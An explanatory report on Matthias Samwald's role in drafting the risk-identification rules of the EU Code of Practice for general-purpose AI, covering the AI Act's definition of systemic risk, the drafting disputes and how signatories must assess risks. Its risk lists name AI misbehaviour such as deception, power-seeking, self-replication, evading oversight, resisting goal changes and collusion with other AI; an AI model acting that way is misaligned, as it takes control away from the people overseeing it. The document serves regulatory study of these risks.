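# Matthias Samwald and the identification of systemic risks under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

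## Who is Matthias Samwald, and how was the Code drafted?

Matthias Samwald is a biomedical AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna. In 2024 and 2025 he chaired the working group that drafted the rules on identifying and assessing systemic risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (the Code). AI developers can sign the Code and follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, organised the drafting, and twelve other independent experts shared the work with Samwald, so it is hard to tell how much of the text is his own.

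Samwald came to AI governance from biology. According to a profile at the KLI, an Austrian research institute where he was a fellow, he studied experimental neurobiology in Vienna and then wrote a doctoral thesis on the Semantic Web and its uses in neuroscience and biomedicine. The Semantic Web is a set of methods for publishing data so that computers can link and interpret them. He also worked at Yale University, in medical informatics and in neurobiology. His website describes him as co-initiator and component leader of U-PGx (Ubiquitous Pharmacogenomics), a €15 million EU project on matching drugs to patients' genes. The project introduced decision software in seven European countries, with thousands of patients and very different hospitals and regulators, and evaluated how well it worked.

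His later work is on language models and how to evaluate and govern them. He is now an associate professor at the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, where he leads a small group, mostly of students. The group studies how general-purpose AI could speed up biomedical research and what large-scale risks it could pose, such as helping malevolent actors. MedUni Vienna's *Samwald Group* emphasizes policy and describes the group's task as developing rules and practices that keep up with the technology.

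### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Among other things, it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. A provider is the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must do considerably more.

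Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to everyone who builds on the model. Under the first condition, a harm that a much weaker model could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however severe it is. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited people to take part in the drafting, paraphrased the definition more loosely. It listed the elements as alternatives, which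 would make the category far wider. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter took the narrower view and treated the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so under the Act regulators also presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, equates this threshold with the scale of GPT-4 (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the finished text). A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the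 tools it can access.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model in this category to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave), protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and track and report serious incidents.

That leaves most of the practical questions open, such as which risks a company should look for and how much testing is enough. For other products, European standards bodies usually settle such details, but standards take years, and the Commission had not even requested one for these models when the drafting of the Code ended. The stopgap was a code of practice. Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt who co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright, traces the idea to a paper that the French, German and Italian governments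 circulated in November 2023. They opposed "un-tested norms" for the largest models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, a phrase that Peukert finds somewhat paradoxical.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must prove compliance in some other way, as the Commission explains in its *General FAQ*. If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own. Companies therefore had good reason to take part in a formally optional process.

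### From the call to the final text

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office published its call and opened a public consultation, which drew 427 responses. On 30 September nearly 1,000 participants attended an online kick-off meeting. The AI Office divided the work among four groups. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright for all providers. The other three dealt only with systemic risk. Samwald's group, Working Group 2, dealt with identifying and assessing it, Working Group 3 with technical safeguards, and Working Group 4 with companies' internal governance. The call asked Samwald's group to detail a list of risks "based on a proposal by the AI Office".

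Each round of drafting went much the same way. The chairs circulated a text, participants discussed it in online meetings and sent written comments, providers had separate workshops with the chairs, and the chairs revised the text. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the kick-off. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) admitted in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the 36-page text was "light in detail". Written comments were due on 28 November, and by 19 December the chairs had a second draft of 66 pages.

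In an information box in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk, and suggested that the draft's discussion of it might belong in the Office's own guidelines. Working Group 2 was responsible for the list of risks, so this is one of the few public signs of a difference of opinion between Samwald's group and the body that had appointed him.

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. The chairs missed the Act's 2 May deadline by more than two months, and the final Code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security Chapter combines the work of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4, so nine chairs and vice-chairs share responsibility for it. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states,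 published their assessments that the Code was adequate. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply the next day. The AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### Who signed

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier Commission list had 28 names, but the eight no longer listed are all little-known firms, so the change matters little for the most advanced models.

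Meta's Chief Global Affairs Officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers (Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta had complained before that the Commission's work in this area stifled innovation. The company is still bound by Article 55 and has to show compliance by other means.

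Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The Act allows providers of ordinary models to skip this chapter, which covers systemic risk, but has no provision for a company that wants to sign only this one. The Commission accepted the signature anyway, and Peukert concludes that there are now in effect three codes.

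The Code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act's binding duties, and even full adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance. Samwald's university made an understandable mistake when it described the Code as containing "binding guidelines" (MedUni Vienna (2025)). Signing still matters in practice, because the Commission has said that for signatories it will focus on whether they keep their commitments.

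### What a chair could decide

The official texts show that Samwald was the only chair of Working Group 2, although MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald helps shape the world's first practice guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024) describes him as "co-chairing" it, and he uses the same word on his website. The first draft of the Code lists him as "Chair" (with his first name misspelt) and reserves "Co-Chair" for the two heads of Working Group 1, Peukert and the computer scientist Nuria Oliver. The title page of the final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), also lists him as chair and names Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as his vice-chairs. "Co-chair" is fair as a loose description of one leader among several. His university also states that he "took the lead" on safety and security, but he did not direct the whole chapter,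 because Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the other two groups behind it.

The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, their ability to run such a process and their independence. They had to declare their interests and could have no financial stake in the outcome. The work was unpaid, and the call described it as weekly commitments with "intensive working periods". Most of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked at institutions outside the EU, but Samwald worked in Vienna.

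The chairs' formal role was to moderate discussions and synthesise what other people submitted, but they also wrote the drafts and the final text, and they did not need consensus to do so. This is unusual. Unlike the head of a European standards committee, who has to bring its members to agreement, the chairs of the Code could adopt rules that some or even most participants rejected, and Peukert reports that they did.

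The chairs could not give the text any legal effect. Providers had to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board had to find it adequate. A chair who insisted on a rule that every large developer refused would have ended up with a code that nobody used. The AI Office was also involved at every earlier stage. It picked the chairs, designed the process, wrote the consultation questions and gave legal advice on the drafts. The European Commission called the Office's role "pivotal" in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Peukert thinks that by 10 July the text already reflected the red lines of everyone who mattered, since otherwise the signatures and the assessment could not have followed within three weeks. This is a reasonable inference from the timetable.

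### The dispute over access

The most prominent complaint about the drafting was that AI companies had too much influence over it. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that model providers had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the rules on advanced AI. Providers, including 15 US companies, had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups, publishers and small firms were mostly limited to upvoting questions by emoji on an online platform (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received structural favours and that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels".

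The second half of that reply is hard to believe, because the European AI Office had announced the special workshops in its own call. Campos counts more than ten of them. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a similar charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, claiming that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access in the final weeks. The two campaign groups also criticised the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting, and announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman over conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

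Peukert gives a better answer than Regnier did. He grants that providers had a privileged position and argues that it was justified. Under Article 56(3) of the Act, providers may be invited to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and independent experts may only "support the process". Only providers have to obey the rules, only they can sign, and they know best how their models work. A chair was also free to meet anyone who asked. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* records two meetings with OpenAI and one each with Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, but also two with the German press agency and one with music publishers. In the last week of June he discussed the final version with the German, Italian and Finnish governments.

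This shows that the arrangement was lawful and that other parties could get a hearing, but it does not rule out that the companies' extra access changed the text, which was the substance of the complaint. Peukert had also held a leading role in the process he was defending. His list concerns copyright, so it is not evidence about whom Samwald met.

Other critics were more concerned about the academics leading the work than about the companies. A piece in Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, objected that these academics, many of them with no legal training, were working without legal rules of procedure, input from the European Parliament or oversight by member states. The claim about Parliament is wrong, or at least overstated. The Commission's timetable lists an invitation from Parliament to the chairs in December 2024, and Peukert says that Parliament was consulted in every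 round. The criticism about member states is stronger. The chairs met their representatives, but Peukert thinks national governments played a minor role because they could not keep up with the pace.

He also has a criticism of his own, that it is unclear who should answer for a rule that turns out to be too weak or too strict. The chairs drafted the Code, the companies signed it, and the AI Office and the AI Board approved it. There was no formal vote, and nobody controlled all three steps. This also limits what anyone can say about Samwald, because the title page names the drafters but does not show which sentences came from a chair's own convictions, which from a company's objection and which from the AI Office's lawyers.

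All the chairs had to sign a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting for five years after the Code's publication. Unless the AI Office gives written permission, Samwald cannot say before 10 July 2030 which rules he proposed and which he argued against.

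## How does the Code tell developers to identify and assess systemic risks?

A developer that signs the Safety and Security Chapter agrees to work out which systemic risks its model poses, study each one, and decide whether they are acceptable before it puts the model on the EU market. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Commitment 2 covers identifying the risks, Commitment 3 covers analysing them, and Appendix 1 covers the kinds of risk to look for. Samwald's working group dealt with this subject, but the final text is joint work.

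Between full risk assessments, signatories run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points they have to describe and justify, such as a certain amount of training compute. They can also reuse earlier assessments that still fit the model.

### Finding the risks

Under Measure 2.1, four risks are on every signatory's list, whatever its model can do. The drafters call them the specified systemic risks and define them in Appendix 1.4:

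- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials. This includes making it much easier for malicious people to develop, acquire or use a weapon, or making the weapon much more harmful.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend or value), deception, power-seeking, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and models that create or improve AI on their own.
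- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition puts particular weight on long conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

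Signatories identify any other systemic risks through an open search. They first list candidates from the five broad types of risk in the Act's definition, which run from public health to society as a whole. They must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and risks to privacy, public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare and democratic processes. They must also consider incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

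The developer then analyses the nature of each candidate risk. The three essential characteristics are the conditions of the legal definition, including the link to the most advanced capabilities. Six more count towards a finding of systemic risk but are not required. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach, materialise fast, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to do disproportionate harm.

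The signatory also looks at where the risk could come from. Appendix 1.3 gives an open-ended list of sources, grouped into what a model can do (capabilities), what it tends to do (propensities), and its configuration and surroundings (affordances and context).

| Kind of source | Sources in Appendix 1.3 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive cyber skills; CBRN and other weapons; serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion and deception; autonomy; learning new tasks; long-term planning and forecasting; reasoning about itself; evading human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research; handling several media; using tools; controlling physical systems |
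| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; "hallucination" and misinformation; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; disregard for the law; power-seeking or harmful resistance to changes in goals; collusion with other AI; conflict or poor coordination with other AI |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable safeguards; risk of theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attack and defence; vulnerability of the affected environment; poor explainability; interaction with other AI; unsuitable uses |

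On this basis, the signatory decides which candidates are systemic risks. The signatory must search for risks, but it is examining its own product and has an interest in identifying few of them.

For every risk on the final list, Measure 2.2 requires risk scenarios, which describe how the risk from the model could lead to actual harm. Signatories decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was stricter, requiring at least one scenario for each risk, including the pathway to harm and the sources of the risk.

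### Analysing them

Commitment 3 has five parts, which can overlap and which signatories may need to repeat.

Measure 3.1 covers information that doesn't depend on the particular model. Signatories can search the literature and incident databases, study competitors' models, review training data, forecast general trends, and interview experts or people the model might affect. How thoroughly they do this should depend on the risk.

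Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations, which test what the model can do, tends to do or causes when people use it. Methods include question sets, red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The evaluations must be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible.

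Model evaluations also have to be "at least state-of-the-art", a standard that the drafters strengthened late in the process. The third draft allowed industry consensus to settle what counted as state of the art. The final glossary says the state of the art goes beyond best practice, which it defines as what providers of these models already accept. A company therefore can't justify a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

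Under Measure 3.3, signatories model the risk, building on their scenarios to trace how it could materialise. Measure 3.4 then requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution, a grid of likelihood against damage, or a single word such as "moderate". The third draft called for numbers where possible. The looser rule is defensible, since there are no good statistics for risks such as a chatbot helping to start a pandemic, but it means that two companies could study the same danger and give the AI Office results that it cannot compare.

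Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after its release. They can collect user feedback, offer rewards for finding flaws, or watch public forums for signs of misuse. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed assessment. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

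Under Commitment 4, the signatory compares these results with criteria that it has set out and justified, leaving a safety margin. It may proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

### An illustration

Suppose a company is about to release a new model and considers two risks. One is harmful manipulation. The other is that machine-written papers could overwhelm scientific peer review, a concern Samwald's research group has raised.

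Manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so the company does not have to search for it. The company could begin with a scenario in which a political operation uses the model to hold personalised conversations with millions of voters before an election. It would gather research on persuasion and reports of earlier campaigns. It might then run an experiment in which some people discuss a political question with the model and others read an ordinary leaflet, and measure how far each group's opinions move. Testing a version of the model without its usual safeguards would better show what a determined attacker could achieve. The risk model would link the steps the attacker must take: obtaining access, running the accounts, reaching voters and changing enough votes to matter. The company might estimate the risk as "unlikely" but "high impact" and compare the measured persuasive ability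 with its predefined tiers. After release, it might look for networks of accounts that behave alike.

The risk to peer review is harder to identify as systemic. No example in Appendix 1.1 mentions science, though "false content" comes close, so the company would have to add the risk as a candidate itself, under risks to society as a whole. Several contributing characteristics fit, because later papers build on bad ones, damage to the literature is difficult to reverse, and a handful of paper mills could cause much of it. The sources of risk the company would note include the model's scalability, its tendency to hallucinate and the vulnerability of a system that relies on unpaid reviewers.

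But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and older models can already write passable papers. To test this, the company could ask journals for submission figures and give reviewers an unlabelled mix of papers by humans, an older model and the new one. If reviewers catch the older model's fabrications but miss the new model's, there is a good case that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. If both get through equally often, the candidate risk does not qualify as systemic, even if the harm to journals is serious.

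The company would still have to show that the risk would have a significant impact on the EU market, perhaps through medical research that companies and regulators rely on, and that it could spread along the value chain, perhaps through writing tools that other firms build on the model. If the risk did not qualify, Commitment 3 would not apply to it. If it did, the company would have to develop scenarios, run evaluations, estimate the risk and monitor it, as it would for manipulation. The only difference is that the company could use other acceptance criteria if capability tiers did not suit the risk.

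### How the list changed

The drafters started with six mandatory risks and ended with four. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination as separate risks. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". They removed discrimination from the mandatory list in the third draft.

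| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
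| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | For potential consideration | Open search |
| Privacy | Signatories may add it | Signatories must consider it | For potential consideration | Open search |
| Child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Signatories must consider it | For potential consideration | Open search |

The entries that stayed on the list also changed. Manipulation at first covered loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which is closer to the peer review concern than anything in the final list. The third draft mentioned large-scale fraud under manipulation, but the final definition does not.

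In their notes to the third draft, the drafters said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the removed risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better: the AI Act's rules for AI systems (the products built on models), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Digital Markets Act for dominant technology companies. They also wanted to avoid locking in too small a set of risks at a time of high uncertainty, although shortening the mandatory list seems somewhat at odds with that aim.

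Signatories still had to select a further risk if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to high-impact capabilities, so critics who called the removed risks "optional" were overstating slightly. But the drafters themselves wrote of additional risks that providers "may choose to assess", which gave the critics some basis for the word.

### The dispute over discrimination and fundamental rights

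The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, complained that the first draft favoured theoretical safety risks over harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. It considered the third draft worse. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), a joint letter to the Commission, signatories including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that companies would now select their own risks instead of investigating what the risks were. They added that independent assessors would not correct this, because they would examine only the risks the company had selected.

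The legal argument is about the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the Act's definition. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider should assess all serious risks that come with its scale, whether or not they arise from its most advanced abilities. The recitals (the Act's explanatory preamble) mention bias, discrimination and privacy. The lawmakers who negotiated the Act took the same side in a public letter.

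The wording of the definition alone favors the drafters' reading. It first requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Significant impact is a separate requirement, and reach is one way to meet it. But *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to show an awkward consequence of this reading. R1 fell below the compute threshold by its maker's figures, but the Commission could have designated it as a model with systemic risk, partly because it had many users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek would then have had to assess whether R1 could help to build a nuclear weapon, but could have avoided assessing bias, a harm that grows with the number of users.

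CDT also cited research on prejudice against speakers of African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for the most advanced models, at least one form of discrimination gets worse with capability. This seems to be the critics' best point, because it meets the drafters' test and so works even if they were right about the law.

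Other laws cover the removed risks less fully than has been claimed. CDT points out that a product can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The GDPR covers privacy, but regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model.

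Developers of open models had the opposite complaint. Hugging Face runs the main platform for sharing such models, and its response, *EU AI Act* (2025), accepts only cyber offence as a risk that developers can measure and mitigate. The company thought that the evidence for CBRN and manipulation risks was too thin and that loss of control was closer to science fiction. It proposed moving these three risks to the list for potential consideration. It also argued that small developers had no scientific consensus to follow, although large companies could produce some vaguely relevant tests. Its evidence on biological risk was a study of the models of the time, which is a poor basis for rules about later, stronger ones. Its point about small developers is better, and the drafters responded by allowing simplified compliance for smaller firms.

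Other companies objected in more general terms. Google granted in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts, but remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe.

The drafters partly accommodated the civil society groups in the final text. They kept the same four mandatory risks and left discrimination off the list, although Hugging Face had wanted it included. But every signatory now has to search for other risks, starting from a list of types that includes risks to fundamental rights. The final text also adds the capability to infringe those rights seriously and persistently to its sources of risk. To count as systemic, a risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities. Intimate images made without consent will probably not meet that requirement, since much weaker models can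 produce them.

### The procedure in 2026

Outsiders can see only part of how companies apply these rules. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety frameworks, which set out their general procedures, and a report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only to the extent needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework, but it is for a hypothetical developer and so is not evidence of what real companies do. The sample draws mainly on the chapter and follows the same order of identification, analysis and acceptance, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

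The Commission has been working out the details with companies in a Signatory Taskforce. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the third meeting covered how to forecast dangerous capabilities and identify manipulation scenarios. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal to require providers to estimate when a future model will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. Signatories had already agreed in Commitment 1 to make these estimates, so the open question was how to do it. One option was to combine the companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast, which the chapter expressly allows. This would give the AI Office a broader view but could hide which company is closest to the next tier.

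It is not surprising that manipulation scenarios needed a meeting. Hugging Face had complained that the third draft left developers to decide what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, and the final definition still leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An advertising company and a regulator may well disagree about where persuasion ends and "strategic distortion" begins.

The fourth meeting, held on 17 July 2026 according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), covered monitoring after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement the tests that companies run before release. Such information matters most for risks that depend on what millions of users do, such as manipulation, because a laboratory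 test can capture only a small part of them.

Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and produce the evidence on request. Now that the AI Office has enforcement powers over new models, it can ask a company why it left a candidate risk such as discrimination off its list.

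## What does Samwald say about frontier AI and how Europe should govern it?

Samwald has said little publicly in his own name about frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). Most of his statements are short quotations in three press releases from his university, each marking a step in his work for the EU. They are weak evidence of what he thinks, because people rarely express doubts in a press release about their own appointment, and the confidentiality declaration prevents him from discussing the drafting. But all his statements reflect the view that good rules and fast progress help each other.

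### His own statements

In November 2024, four days after the first draft of the Code came out, MedUni Vienna quoted Samwald on why he had taken the job. He saw great potential for general-purpose models in biomedicine, such as faster research and better diagnoses, but he also wanted people to take the systemic risks seriously. His examples ranged from large-scale disinformation to "fundamental challenges in the control of autonomous AI systems". These resemble manipulation and loss of control, which were both on the draft's list of mandatory risks, so his examples may reflect the draft as much as his own view of which risks matter most.

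He also answered the complaint that the EU regulates too much. He argued that American states were each writing different rules, whereas Europe could offer companies one clear framework, which might lower the cost of developing AI and prevent risks more effectively. A single framework does cost developers less than a patchwork of rules, since they can run one set of tests instead of a different set for each of the twenty-seven member states. But he did not compare it with having no rules, and a developer that would otherwise have done no risk assessment will pay more under the Code.

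In August 2025, with the Code finished, Samwald told MedUni Vienna that the rules would probably form the basis for international agreements and that they created "the necessary foundation of trust". He said the task now was to "massively accelerate" the development of safe frontier AI in Europe, and called this his next challenge.

He didn't explain how trust would speed up development. Perhaps hospitals and companies buy more readily from developers they trust, but a lack of trust probably isn't the main thing holding Europe back. In April 2026 the AI Office convened a forum of experts on this question. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises their answers. The experts said the most urgent needs were computing infrastructure and the energy to run it. They also pointed to a lack of capital for growing companies,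 legal uncertainty over training data, and difficulty attracting and keeping talent. A chapter on safety can do little about any of these. The experts did count Europe's "regulatory strength" as leverage, but for securing access to frontier models, most of which come from outside the EU.

Samwald's other publication that month, *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025), lists a second affiliation for him, the "Accelerate Europe Initiative". There appears to be no reliable public information about what this is.

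The paper also contains the most detailed policy proposals with his name on them, though three of his co-authors wrote the original draft and he supervised the project. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that institutions and countries with money, computing power and automated laboratories could pull far ahead of the rest, capturing patents and markets even if their rivals were only slightly behind. They want governments to fund flexible robotic laboratories and widen researchers' access to the best models. To prevent misuse, they ask for care in applying AI to dangerous biological agents, and for common international standards on monitoring and transparency that cover both AI models and laboratory automation. They also think traditional governance is too slow for science at this speed, and suggest rules that regulators monitor continuously and revise often, possibly with the help of AI.

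In an undated mission statement for his research group, available in a copy of his website, Samwald combines the same two concerns. He writes that he wants to explore how general-purpose AI can "radically accelerate scientific research", and he treats removing barriers to new therapies and reducing large-scale risks as complementary tasks. He worries about misuse by malevolent actors, a standard concern in AI safety. A concern more particular to him is that AI could break down the established processes by which scientists evaluate and oversee research.

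Samwald's latest statement dates from June 2026, when he joined the Scientific Panel. In MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026), he says that AI is starting to reshape science, the economy and government, and that "our institutions are racing to keep up". He also calls trustworthy and capable AI "two sides of the same coin". He says independent expertise ensures that the rules are effective and "not just an added layer of bureaucracy", a worry he had already addressed in 2024. "Ensures" is too strong, because the panel can only advise.

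Samwald is not known to have said publicly when AI might match or surpass human abilities, or how likely a catastrophe is. He does not discuss either question in the interviews and press material in English and German, but he may have done so in open letters or on social media.

### What the nine chairs asked for

When the European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security Chapter issued a statement. It is far more specific than anything Samwald has said alone, but it is a joint text and doesn't show which points came from whom. The chairs call their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and list what the Commission still had to do for the regime to succeed.

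They wanted a fixed schedule for revising the chapter, for example every two years, so that companies would know when the rules might change. Independent experts and other interested parties would contribute, though a review could be less extensive than the original nine-month drafting process. In very rare cases the Commission could make an emergency update that took effect immediately, and between updates the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments. The statement does not specify how an emergency update would apply to companies that had signed the earlier text. Signing is voluntary, so a company that disliked the change could presumably withdraw and prove its compliance another way.

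The chairs also thought the law gave whistleblowers too little protection, and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for reports about AI. People who used it could remain anonymous and would have the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a response, options for going public and clarity about trade secrets. There is a good case for this, because the Code relies on companies to examine their own products, and employees may be the only people who know when a company ignores a bad test result.

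The chairs backed a proposal by a group of AI experts to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They were just as concerned about whom the Office could hire. Their model was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has no regulation to enforce but had recruited specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by sending headhunters to California, paying much more than government normally does, and hiring quickly. The chairs warned that if the Commission carried on as usual, many of these people would go to London instead of Brussels.

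The chairs also proposed a foresight unit for the AI Office, made up of people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. They had watched the Office's staff work from one urgent deadline to the next, so it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development and think about what it meant for the Office. And they wanted the Office to play a much more active part in international discussions, while respecting trade secrets and security, because companies' risk reports would give it information that nobody else had.

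### How many companies should the rules cover?

The request with the widest consequences was about the chapter's scope. The chairs had written it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they say they had repeatedly told the AI Office this. They feared that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon bring in many more.

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because computation gets cheaper. The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a developer needs about 2,900 of them to reach 10^25 in that time. Once chips are twice as fast, 1,450 are enough, and more developers can afford to reach the threshold unless the new chips also cost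 twice as much. Meanwhile, the leading companies train with far more computation, so a model that only just reaches the threshold falls further behind theirs over time.

The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will be above the threshold within a few years. One company can have many models, so this number isn't directly comparable with their figure of 5 to 15 providers.

They suggested four remedies. The Commission could raise or otherwise update the threshold, give companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk, explore thresholds based on capabilities or other factors, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The last remedy would have reduced the range of risks covered as well as the number of companies, so it would also have settled the dispute over discrimination largely in the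 drafters' favour.

The legal case for a narrow scope is strong because the Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, while the compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is fixed. A narrow scope also makes practical sense, because a weaker model usually adds little danger when a much stronger one is already on the market. A safety unit of 100 people could assign several staff to each of 15 companies, but with 300 models it would have one person for every three models, and the most important reports might get no more attention than the rest. A broad scope would also place a heavy burden on small developers, as Hugging Face had warned.

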